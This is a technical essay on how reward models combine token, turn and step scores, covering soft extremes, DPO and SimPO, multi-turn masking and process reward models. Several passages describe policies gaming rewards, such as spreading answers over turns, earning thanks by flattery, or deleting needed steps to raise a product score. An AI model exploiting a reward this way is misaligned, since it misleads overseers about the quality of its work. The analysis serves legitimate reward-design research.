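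In the first task, a small language model learned to write a five-token prompt that helps another model, RoBERTa-large, classify texts. The prompts it found don't read like instructions. One of them, "MovieMovieFilm rated Grade", reached 94.18% accuracy on the film-review dataset SST-2. Yang and colleagues ranked the five sampled prompts by the gap between the classifier's probability for the right label and its highest probability for a wrong one. They then used each token's score as a separate reward for the prompt-writing model.

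In the second task, summarising news articles, they ranked three sampled summaries by Meteor, a metric that compares a text with a reference. They trained the summariser on the dataset's reference summaries, weighting each token's loss by the token's score divided by the sum of the scores in that summary. To avoid testing on the metric used for ranking, they evaluated the summaries with ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure overlap with the reference.

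The first three columns below give classification accuracy in percent. The others give the average of three ROUGE scores for two sizes of the T5 language model.

| Rule | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News | CNN/DailyMail, T5-small | XSum, T5-small | CNN/DailyMail, T5-base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 32.63 | 23.71 | 34.42 |
| Sum | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 32.37 | 23.33 | 34.18 |
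| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 32.49 | 23.67 | 34.26 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 31.77 | 22.85 | 33.74 |

The mean and the sum give the same results on the prompt task because every prompt has five tokens, so the scaled mean equals the sum. Yang and colleagues note that the soft maximum beats the sum on Yelp and AG News, and suggest that a few key tokens, such as "Tags" or "Category", make a prompt good. But the margin is 0.1 points on Yelp and 0.5 on AG News, and the standard deviations for these rules range from 0.5 to 2.5 points.

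There is also little reason to expect a difference on this task. With scores between 0 and 1 and a temperature of 2, the soft extremes stay very close to an average. For five tokens, each equals the mean plus or minus a constant, to within about 0.06 before scaling. The constant is the same for every five-token prompt, so it cancels in the loss. The experiment therefore compared four nearly identical functions and provides little evidence about whether the best token should determine the score.

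The results are clearer for summarisation, where the mean came first on all three ROUGE scores and the soft maximum came last, with standard deviations of at most 0.17. Still, moving from the sum to the mean raised the scores by only 0.24 to 0.38 points. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues replaced the token scores with one learned score per summary, which lowered the results by 0.94 to 1.28 points compared with the mean. The summariser therefore gained more from having token-level weights than from using a mean instead of a sum to produce them.

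### Length in the soft minimum and maximum

To explain why the soft minimum suits summarisation, Yang and colleagues write that it "is not confounded by individual lengths". Their formula doesn't support this. Suppose all m tokens have the same score c. The sum inside the logarithm is then m · exp(−c/τ), and the formulas give

soft minimum = c − τ · log m

soft maximum = c + τ · log m.

Doubling the length lowers the soft minimum by τ · log 2, which is 1.39 at a temperature of 2. Token scores range from 0 to 1, so changing every token from the worst possible score to the best would raise the soft minimum by only 1. Doubling the length raises the soft maximum by the same τ · log 2.

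The pair from the start of the section shows how much this matters. Each soft extreme splits into a part that depends on the scores and a part that depends only on length:

| | Score part | Length part | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft minimum, A | 0.60 | −2.77 | −2.17 |
| Soft minimum, B | 0.39 | −4.16 | −3.77 |
| Soft maximum, A | 0.60 | 2.77 | 3.37 |
| Soft maximum, B | 0.41 | 4.16 | 4.57 |

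The soft minimum is 1.59 higher for A than for B, and length accounts for 1.39 of that difference. The soft maximum is higher for B only because of length, since the part that depends on the token scores is higher for A. The true maximum is also higher for B, but because B ends with a score of 0.8.

B cannot win under this soft minimum, whatever its tokens score. Even if all eight of its tokens scored 1 and all four of A's scored 0, A would still be ahead, at −2.77 to −3.16. At this temperature, the shorter response wins regardless of token scores whenever the other is more than 1.65 times as long. Under the soft maximum, the longer response always wins above the same ratio. A plain sum has no such cutoff, because a long response with low enough scores can always lose to a shorter one.

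Yang and colleagues illustrate the length bias of the sum with two responses of 5 and 15 tokens, in which every token scores 1. The sums are 5 and 15, and the scaled means are both 10. Their soft minimum, which they leave out of the example, would give −22.2 and −44.2. It would favour the shorter response by 22, more than twice the 10 by which the sum favours the longer one.

The soft minimum may have done almost as well as the mean partly because the summariser received only the token weights within each reference summary, not the response score. A bias towards short responses could therefore affect the summariser only by distorting how the reward model distributed scores among tokens. The sampled summaries may also have been similar in length. Yang and colleagues varied the temperature of the soft minimum from 0.25 to 4, which changes the length term by a factor of 16, and the average ROUGE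 score stayed between 32.47 and 32.51, so the length term evidently did little harm in that setup. Best-of-n selection or PPO would use the response score directly, and the preference for short responses would then have its full effect.

Yang and colleagues say the soft maximum did poorly because a few keywords rarely make a good summary. But their soft maximum also favours longer summaries and sends more gradient to tokens that already have high scores. The comparison doesn't show which of these explains the result.

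The length term is easy to remove by dividing by m inside the logarithm:

length-free soft maximum = τ · log[(exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)) / m],

and likewise for the soft minimum. A response whose tokens all score c then gets exactly c at any length. For A and B, this leaves the score parts in the table above, and at a temperature of 2 the soft maximum now prefers A.

A developer who wants the highest-scoring token to determine the result also needs a much lower temperature. At 0.05, the length-free soft maximum gives 0.64 for A and 0.70 for B, so it ranks B higher, as the true maximum does. But B's last token then receives 99.8% of B's gradient, compared with 15% at a temperature of 2, so almost all the smoothing that made the soft version easier to train is lost.

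Even a true minimum tends to fall as a response gets longer, because an added token can lower it but never raise it. If the scores of m tokens were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the expected minimum would be 1/(m + 1), which is 0.20 for four tokens and 0.11 for eight. Scores at neighbouring positions are usually similar, so the real effect should be weaker. The same concern applies to taking the minimum over the steps of a solution, although there are far fewer steps than tokens.

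### Averaging with and without training for it

A more recent comparison seems to be strong evidence against averaging. In *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025) used best-of-n selection to get less harmful answers from Llama2-7B, a model without safety training. They scored each answer either from its last token or from an average across its tokens. Two other models, Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, then classified the selected answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage classified as unsafe, so lower is better.

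| Test prompts | Judge | No selection | Last token | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic red-teaming | Llama Guard 2 | 32.5 | 18.7 | 31.6 |
| Anthropic red-teaming | MD-Judge | 56.6 | 35.7 | 59.0 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Llama Guard 2 | 31.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | MD-Judge | 22.2 | 13.4 | 16.7 |
| Salad-Bench | Llama Guard 2 | 35.2 | 17.7 | 43.4 |
| Salad-Bench | MD-Judge | 68.3 | 43.4 | 77.3 |
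| Real-Toxic-Prompt | Llama Guard 2 | 16.4 | 9.5 | 13.2 |
| Real-Toxic-Prompt | MD-Judge | 65.9 | 42.3 | 53.5 |

Averaging did worse than the last token in seven of the eight rows, and in three it did worse than no selection at all.

Deng and colleagues' reward model reads the hidden states of the language model being aligned, instead of being a fine-tuned language model with a scoring head. It applies a separate linear classifier, or probe, to each layer, and a softmax gate weights the layers' outputs and combines them into one score. The "average across tokens" was therefore most likely an average of hidden states, although they don't say so explicitly. Averaging the scores instead would give the same result for a single linear probe, as it would for a linear head, but the gate could create a difference if its weights depend on the input.

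It's also unclear whether the probes were trained for averaging. Deng and colleagues describe training them only on the hidden states at the end of each response, and don't mention retraining them for the comparison. If they reused the probes, they applied a classifier fitted to one kind of vector to a different kind, which would likely give poor results even if averaging is a sound rule.

Deng and colleagues suggest that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. That could make the score worse at selecting safe answers, but even pure noise would pick answers about as unsafe as unselected ones. On Salad-Bench, the averaged score picked clearly more unsafe answers, so it must have been systematically wrong there. The error could come from a mismatch between how the model was trained and how it was used. It could also come from length, since the unsafe answers tend to be longer and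 more complex in the examples they print from models without safety training. The result is a good reason not to average token scores from a model built to give its score at the last token, but it is weak evidence about a model trained to average.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for averaging, using language models of 3.8 and 8 billion parameters. It scores short segments of text instead of tokens, and its Bradley–Terry loss uses the mean of the segment scores. In one experiment with the 3.8-billion-parameter policy, this mean was about as good a response score as a conventional reward model's. The policy trained with only the mean, given as a single reward for the whole response, won 27.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, after a correction for length,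 and 30.9% on the harder Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the conventional reward model won 27.1% and 31.3%.

The experiment doesn't show that the mean is better than a sum or an extreme. Its main ablations vary how Yin and colleagues divide the text and normalise the rewards, but they all use the mean. Yin and colleagues chose the mean after looking at their preference data, where the preferred responses seemed better on average because they contained key phrases that answered the question, such as "bristlecone pines" and "4,000" in an example about which trees live longest. But Yang and colleagues also cited the presence of a few key phrases as their reason for using a soft maximum in the prompt task. Yin and colleagues say that the choice should depend on the task and dataset.

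### Sums and averages in DPO and SimPO

Sums and averages of token scores also appear in methods that have no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy itself on preference pairs. The policy's own probabilities then define a reward. As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, write it out, the reward for a response y to a prompt x is

R(x, y) = V(x) + Σₜ β · log[π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)],

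where π(yₜ) and π₀(yₜ) are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to token yₜ after the prompt and the preceding tokens. The constant β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as in the RLHF objective. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. What remains is a sum of position scores, each of which is β times a log-ratio.

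A token scores above zero if training has made it more likely, and below zero if less likely. With β = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens that each became 10% more likely totals 0.95, and a response of 200 such tokens totals 1.91. Many small changes can outweigh a large change at the one token where the responses meaningfully differ.

These log-ratios can be negative, unlike the scores of Yang and colleagues, so whether the total tends to rise or fall with length depends on which model wrote the response. If the trained policy wrote it, the expected log-ratio at each token is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two probability distributions differ, so the total tends to rise. If the starting model wrote it, the expected log-ratio is minus such a divergence, and the total tends to fall. Someone who uses a DPO-trained model to score another model's responses should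 therefore check how the score varies with length on those responses.

SimPO, a later method, drops the starting model and uses an average. According to Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *TreeBoN*, its reward is based on

(1/m) · Σₜ log π(yₜ).

Averaging here removes a penalty on length. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so each token added to a sum lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. The log probabilities of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each sum to −34.7, and those of a hundred sum to −69.3, but the average is −0.69 in both cases. Averaging also brings the dilution described earlier. A run of predictable tokens raises the average, whether or not it makes the response better.

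Qiu and colleagues tried summed and averaged versions of both rewards in a tree search. Their method generates 128 partial responses, keeps the highest-scoring quarter, continues each of those in four different ways, and repeats this until the responses are complete. The reward under test only decides which partial responses survive. A conventional reward model picks the final answer. GPT-4 then compared that answer with the result of ordinary best-of-n with 128 samples, on 100 prompts with three random seeds. With a limit of 384 tokens, the search won the following percentages of comparisons:

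| Score for partial responses | Summed | Divided by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-ratio to the starting model, as in DPO | 61.5 | 59.1 |
| Log-probability alone, as in SimPO | 21.7 | 22.0 |

The margins of error are between 2.4 and 2.9 points, so neither row shows a clear difference between the sum and the average. By contrast, removing the starting model from the score lowered performance by about 40 points.

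The search design made a difference between sum and average unlikely. Each round adds at most 96 tokens, so most of the partial responses in a round have the same length, and dividing their scores by the same number doesn't change their order. Qiu and colleagues also applied SimPO's formula to a model trained with DPO, so the lower row isn't a fair test of SimPO. A SimPO-trained model would have learned to give preferred responses a higher average log-probability.

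Ordinary best-of-n compares complete responses, whose lengths can differ. When Qiu and colleagues used the summed DPO reward to pick among 128 complete responses, it outperformed the conventional reward model at a limit of 192 tokens but did much worse at 384. The candidates came from a model that had not been through DPO, so the sums would tend to fall with length, which may have contributed to the poor result at 384. Further tests would be needed to show that this is the whole explanation, because a version that divides the kth token's log-ratio by k, giving late tokens little weight, performed similarly.

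## Scoring a conversation with several turns

The examples so far have had one prompt and one response, but a chat assistant usually replies several times. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a customer in its second reply that a device is out of warranty, and corrects itself in its fourth and last. The last reply should score high given the history before it, because correcting the mistake was the right response, but the four replies together should score lower because the customer was misinformed for two turns.

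Under the final-position rule, code reads the score from the end of the last reply, whether it is scoring a response or a whole conversation. The score's meaning depends on the pairs used to train the model.

### What pairs with a shared history teach

Preference data for conversations usually follows the format of Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset, which set the pattern. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at every turn. The worker picked one and continued from it, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Each comparison consists of a shared history and two candidates for the next reply. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) uses the data in this form, with 170,000 conversations that each have one final reply labelled good and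 another labelled bad. Test sets often have the same format. *Amulet* (2025), which evaluates language models as judges, defines a test instance as a conversation with two candidates for the last assistant turn.

Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, even if the amount differs between prompts. Here the prompt includes the assistant's earlier replies, so two models that differ only in whether they deduct 5 points for the warranty error in the history have the same loss.

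The history still matters for training. If one candidate corrects an earlier error and the other repeats it, the pair trains the model to score the correction higher, so the model learns to score the last reply in context. The output at the final token can draw on every turn through attention, but the loss doesn't tie the score to the quality of the earlier replies.

In the harmlessness half of the HH data, workers picked the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations got worse as they went on. Both candidates in a late pair follow the same bad history, so even a large effect of that history on their scores can cancel when the two are compared. Bai and colleagues measured accuracy by turn and found it slightly higher on the first exchange and nearly constant afterwards. Their models could therefore rank next replies about as well late in a conversation as early on, but this accuracy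 doesn't measure how well they rank conversations with different histories.

A developer using best-of-n to select the next reply needs a score for the last reply, since all candidates share the same history. Someone searching a log for the worst conversations compares scores across different histories, and the training loss does not constrain how those scores differ.

Pairs that differ over several turns do constrain them. In *MUSIC*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 31,000 such pairs by having Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant. In the rejected conversation, the assistant made up a related but different instruction at every turn and answered that instead of the user's. They added these pairs to about 73,000 ordinary ones, most of which had a single turn or differed only in the last. The reward models trained with and without the added pairs used the same aggregation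 rule, a linear head on the final hidden state of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

To test the models, Li and colleagues used each one to choose among 2, 4 or 8 candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations and preferred those whose replies the augmented model had chosen. Accuracy on RewardBench, which is mostly single-turn, rose from 85.7% to 87.2%.

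This is good evidence that the new pairs help a model choose the next reply, but weaker evidence that the model can score a whole conversation, because the candidates at each turn shared a history. A model could also often tell the two conversations in a training pair apart from the final exchange alone, because every rejected reply, including the last, answers the wrong instruction. A stricter training set would include pairs of conversations that end equally well but differ in the middle.

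### Which positions belong in a sum or mean

A developer who sums or averages position scores has to decide whether to include scores from the conversation history. Under a causal mask, these scores are the same for both candidates, as they are for a shared prompt, so they cancel when the candidates' sums are compared but not when their means are compared.

For example, two possible replies follow the same history of 90 positions. Reply A has 10 positions that score 0.9 each, and reply B has 30 that score 0.6 each. The table shows the result for two possible average scores over the history.

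| Rule | History average | A | B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum over the whole conversation | 0.5 | 54 | 63 | B |
| Sum over the whole conversation | 0 | 9 | 18 | B |
| Mean over the whole conversation | 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.525 | A |
| Mean over the whole conversation | 0 | 0.090 | 0.150 | B |
| Mean over the reply only | any | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

In the sum, B leads by 9 whatever the history contains. If H is the sum of the history scores, the difference between the means is

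(H + 9)/100 − (H + 18)/120 = H/600 − 0.06.

Reply A ranks higher when H, the sum of the history scores, is above 36, an average of 0.4 per history position. The ranking of the two replies therefore depends on scores that were fixed before either reply began.

Training on such a mean also sends gradient to the history. If the labeller preferred A, training pushes each history score up in proportion to 1/600, compared with 1/100 for each position in A. Over the 90 history positions, this adds up to 0.15, more than the 0.10 that A's ten positions receive together. If the labeller preferred B, training pushes the history scores down. The history scores therefore come to predict whether a short or a long reply will win.

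The remedy is a reply mask, a row of numbers rₜ that are 1 for the tokens of the reply, including its end token, and 0 everywhere else:

R = Σₜ rₜsₜ / Σₜ rₜ.

The reply mask is separate from the attention mask. If the code sets the attention mask to 0 over the history, the network scores the reply without its context. The attention mask should stay at 1 for every real token, and the reply mask should apply only when the code combines the scores. Lambert describes the same practice in multi-turn training, where developers mask all previous turns from the loss.

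Summing the per-token outputs without a reply mask gives the right difference between two conversations' scores only when their histories match. If the conversations diverge early, the user's messages differ too, and an unmasked sum gives the policy credit for what the user wrote. A mask for scoring a whole conversation should include every assistant reply and exclude every user message.

### A score for every reply

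A developer can score each reply and then combine the turn scores, instead of pooling all the assistant's tokens. To get the turn scores, the developer can run the network once over the whole conversation and read the score at the end token of each reply, or cut the conversation after each reply and score each prefix separately. In a causal model, the two methods give the same scores up to rounding.

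The single pass takes less compute. For four exchanges of 500 tokens each, it processes 2,000 positions, while separate passes process 500 + 1,000 + 1,500 + 2,000 = 5,000 unless the inference engine reuses earlier computation. Separate passes are necessary when the engine returns only one result per sequence. They are also safer if the chat template formats the last reply differently from earlier ones, because the prefix then has different tokens from the same part of the full conversation.

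The end of an earlier reply is a better place to read a score than the middle of a reply. A reward model trained on comparisons from every turn has been trained on conversations that end after one reply, after two, and so on. In a longer conversation, its score at the end of the second reply is the same score it would give the conversation if it ended there, and the loss directly trained scores at the ends of conversations like that.

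But each turn score includes an arbitrary offset that depends on the history before it. Two conversations that start from the same prompt have the same history only at the first turn, so the offsets at later turns don't cancel when the conversations are compared. Suppose a reward model scores any reply 1 point higher when the user has just expressed thanks. One such turn in four raises the mean by 0.25, whether the assistant earned the thanks by solving the problem or by flattering the user. Training a policy on the mean would then reward it for getting thanks either way.

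### Combining the turn scores

The invented conversations below show how much the choice matters. Each has the highest score under one rule.

| Conversation | Turn scores | Last | Mean | Sum | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | **1.0** |
| One slip | 2.0, −0.5, 2.0 | 2.0 | **1.17** | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Slow start | 0.0, 0.3, 2.5 | **2.5** | 0.93 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
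| Long | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | **4.0** | 0.8 |

Using just the last score penalizes a poor early reply only if it makes the final reply worse. This suits tasks where only the resolution matters, but not those where an early reply can do harm, such as giving medical advice.

The mean gives every reply equal weight, so one bad reply lowers the score less in a longer conversation. Any reply that scores below the running average lowers the mean, which creates an incentive to end the conversation early if the policy can influence when it ends.

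With a sum, more turns raise the score as long as each turn's score is positive, so a policy could gain by spreading one answer over five replies. The zero point is again arbitrary. Subtracting 0.5 from every turn score leaves the long conversation with 1.5 and the one with a slip with 2.0, which reverses their order. Reinforcement learning often uses a discounted sum, in which each turn's weight is γ times the previous turn's. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) gives this as the traditional objective. With the original scores and γ = 0.9, the long conversation still leads, at 3.28 against 3.17, but the discount gives the final answer the least weight. If every conversation has the same number of replies, the plain sum and the mean rank them identically.

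Taking the minimum gives the conversation the score of its lowest-scoring reply. This suits a safety review, where one dangerous answer in ten should stand out, but it gives an assistant no credit for correcting an earlier mistake.

Some systems avoid combining turn scores by rewarding an outcome. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward that is non-zero only when an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved issue occurs. A single reward for the whole conversation can still go through a combination rule. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) represents a dialogue by the mean of its turn rewards and, when it has only one reward for the dialogue, copies that reward to every turn. The mean of the copies equals the original reward, whereas their sum would be the original reward multiplied by the number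 of turns.

### Experiments on turns and whole conversations

The main argument for judging whole conversations is that the value of some replies shows only in later turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but a rater who sees only that turn can't tell, because the benefit depends on what the user says next.

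Combining turn scores recovers part of this benefit. If a question scores 0.3 and the informed answer after it scores 1.6, the mean is 0.95. If a hasty answer scores 1.0 and the patched answer after it scores 0.2, the mean is 0.6. A policy trained on the mean of the whole exchange would learn to ask first, while a policy trained one reply at a time would learn to answer immediately, because 1.0 is higher than 0.3.

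Shani and colleagues tested their approach with T5 language models in simulated teacher-student lessons, with feedback that compared entire conversations. Their multi-turn methods clearly beat single-turn baselines. The methods differed from the baselines in both the feedback and how the policy plans ahead, so the result supports training on whole conversations but doesn't show how to combine several turn scores into one.

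In *InterMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing the two kinds of label directly. They collected 32,459 human preference annotations on conversations that mix text and images. Annotators judged single turns first, then whole conversations. The team then trained judge models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version compared two replies after a shared history, and the other compared complete conversations that began with the same question. Both used the Bradley–Terry loss.

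Turn-level training captured human preferences better than conversation-level training. But judge models trained on whole conversations generalized to turn-level preferences more easily than turn-trained models did to conversation-level preferences. This complicates advice to collect only turn labels. Chen and colleagues attribute the easier transfer to conversation-level preferences being more stable. The experiment varies what people label and what the model compares, but it doesn't combine turn scores into a conversation score.

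Simply adding conversation history to ordinary preference pairs seems to help little. *AIR* (2025) compared preference data with single-turn and multi-turn contexts. The multi-turn data raised scores on the second turn of MT-Bench, a two-turn chat test, by 0.7, but brought no gain on single-turn benchmarks.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean of the turn scores as the reward for a whole conversation in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, acted as a clinical counsellor and wrote up to four replies to a patient played by another language model. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation up to that point.

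Multi-turn training fills the history with the policy's own replies, and one hope was that this would let the reward model detect repetition. In single-turn training, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" had grown from almost none to about 60%. But in multi-turn training, as in single-turn training, the reward kept rising while the score on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, rose and then fell. In the single-turn run, the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and dropped to 3.37 by the last step. Because the decline appears in both settings, it isn't evidence against averaging the turn scores in particular, but it does show that averaging doesn't prevent the decline when the turn scores themselves reward the wrong things.

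Baldo and colleagues also tried adding penalties for habits that a language model had identified during training. Instead of averaging these penalties across replies, they subtracted the full penalty from the conversation's score once if the habit appeared in any reply. With the weight of 0.5 from their single-turn runs, one offending reply in four lowers the conversation's score by 0.5, whereas taking 0.5 off that reply's own score would lower the mean by only 0.125. MindEval scores stayed high in this version, but it added new information as well as a new rule, so the result can't be attributed to the rule.

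None of these experiments compares the last score, mean, sum and minimum over turns while keeping the reward model fixed. Such a test would also need reliable judgments of whole conversations, which language models may not provide. On Chen and colleagues' comparisons, five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, agreed with people on 50% to 54% of turns and 51% to 55% of whole conversations, where guessing would give 50%. Those conversations included images and the models are no longer current, but human labels would be safer until a newer model agrees well with people on the same comparisons.

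## Combining scores given to the steps of a solution

Process reward models score each step of a worked solution, usually in mathematics, and are trained with a label for every step. Their scores therefore avoid the arbitrary offsets that affect turn scores in a conversation, and a step score of 0.9 means the same thing on any problem and at any point in the solution. The appropriate rule for combining step scores depends on what the labels meant.

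### Labels for individual steps

Much later work follows the design that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues used in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They trained a language model to write solutions with one step per line, then asked people to label each step positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The reward model's output after the last token of a step is the score for that step. If pₖ is the predicted probability that step k is correct, and yₖ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for an incorrect one, the loss that Lambert gives is

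L = −Σₖ [yₖ log pₖ + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − pₖ)].

A step with a predicted probability of 0.3 adds 0.36 to the loss if it is incorrect and 1.20 if it is correct. Implementations put the label on the token that separates two steps, such as a line break, and leave all other tokens out of the loss. Unlike a loss on summed scores, this loss constrains each step's score separately. Models trained only on outcomes can also help locate faulty steps. Nikulkov tested this using the change in score from the end of one step to the end of the next, but these models have no labels at those points to determine what their scores mean.

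Labeling steps neutral when they are misleading but technically valid leaves the decision about whether to count them as correct for later. If a step has probabilities of 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative, its score is 0.9 when neutral counts as correct and 0.7 when it doesn't. Multiplying the scores of four such steps widens the gap, giving 0.66 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

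### Two solutions under each rule

Suppose solution A has step probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, and solution B has 0.7 at all four steps.

| Rule | Solution score | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Minimum | lowest pₖ | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Last step | pₙ | 0.90 | 0.70 |

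A's third step is probably wrong, so A scores lower than B under the product, the minimum and the geometric mean. The ordinary mean gives that step's low score less influence, and the last-step rule doesn't use it.

Lightman and colleagues use the product because they want the probability that every step is correct. By the chain rule of probability, the product equals that probability if each pₖ is the chance that step k is correct given that all earlier steps are, even if the steps aren't independent. Their labels fit this reading well because they stop at the first incorrect step, so the model trains only on steps whose predecessors are correct. For the same reason, using the last step's score is risky with such a model. If A's third step is wrong, the 0.9 after it is a score for a kind of position that the labels never covered.

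Multiplying many small numbers can cause numerical problems, so *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) adds the logarithms of the step scores instead. For A, the logarithms total −1.52, and exp(−1.52) is 0.22. A score of zero has no finite logarithm, so the code should also set a tiny lower limit on the step scores.

Multiplying step scores makes sense only when they are probabilities. Some process reward models output real numbers that can be negative, and two bad steps scoring −2 and −3 would multiply to 6. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore uses the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models with real-valued scores. Conventions also differ between fields. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which is about agents that analyse data, describes the sum and the mean as the typical rules.

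### The product falls as steps are added

If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.60 for ten. The other four rules give 0.95 in both cases.

Some of this penalty is justified, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. But the size of the penalty is right only if the step scores are accurate. If steps that score 0.95 are correct 99.5% of the time, a solution with ten such steps has about a 95% chance of being free of errors, while the product of its scores is only about 0.60.

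The number of steps also depends on how the developer splits the text. Developers commonly split at line breaks, but in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) allow a step to be any run of tokens and aim for about 16 steps per solution. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.77 for five steps and 0.44 for 16, so the same text could get either score depending on how it is split. All the candidates for a problem need the same splitting method, which should match the one used in training.

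A policy or a search procedure could exploit the penalty by leaving out steps. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, gives the example of a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, whose product is 0.45. Deleting the third step raises the product to 0.65, even if the step was necessary to the argument. The geometric mean rises only from 0.82 to 0.87. Deleting a step with score p divides the product by p, so the product can never fall if the other scores stay the same. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below it, and the minimum rises only if the deleted step had the single lowest score.

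In practice, deleting a step also changes the other scores, because the reward model rescores the shortened solution and may give later steps lower scores. To measure the net effect, Zheng took pools of 32 solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and replaced one solution in each pool with a copy of a solution that had a step deleted. On average across seven reward models and both benchmarks, the selected solution changed more often under the product than under the geometric mean (by 9.6 percentage points), the minimum (10.1) or the last step (12.7).

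The gap was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which itself used the product. Among pools where the replacement had not removed a previous winner, the selection changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems under the product and 7 under the geometric mean, and on 17 and 11 of 302 MATH-500 problems. Differences that small could be due to chance. On the unedited pools, both rules chose 447 correct answers out of 500 on GSM8K, while on MATH-500 the product chose 372 and the geometric mean 369. Although the product favors omissions, Zheng found no loss of accuracy from using it with this model.

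### Early results and their disagreement

Work on step scores grew out of an experiment without step labels. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict whether a solution reaches the right answer. One version made this prediction only at the final token, and the other made it at every token, with each token given the label of the whole solution. The every-token version learned more slowly at first but ended up better, while the final-token version soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting at every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning along the way instead of memorising answers.

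Lightman and colleagues then compared step labels with outcome labels. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 sampled solutions each, their process reward model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time. The figure was 63.8% for an outcome reward model read at the final token and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results when smaller models were trained on identical solutions. This is good evidence for labelling steps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for combining step scores, because the labels and the rule changed together.

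In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the combining rule by comparing the minimum, the product and the last step's score on one process reward model. The last step's score was best for selecting solutions. Earlier work had favoured the minimum, and they attribute the difference to the labels used to train their model. Using only the last step's score makes a process reward model something like an outcome model, yet theirs still outperformed an actual outcome model. Snell and colleagues infer that step labels may help mainly by improving what the network learns, which is close to the explanation Cobbe and colleagues gave for training at every token.

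### Correct so far, or likely to end well

Snell and colleagues used labels from Monte Carlo estimation, a cheap substitute for human labelling. A language model starts from the end of a step and writes several completions of the solution, and the label is the share that reach the right answer. The label therefore estimates how likely a correct answer is from that point, whereas a human label records whether the step itself is correct.

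Suppose two solutions to a hard problem have these scores:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

If each score is the probability of reaching a right answer, C is the better choice. Its early scores are low because the problem is hard, and the third step overcame the difficulty. Multiplying the scores counts that difficulty twice, and taking the minimum penalizes C for it even though it has been resolved. The last score already takes the whole solution into account. If each score is instead the probability that the step is correct, C probably contains two errors, which the last score doesn't reflect.

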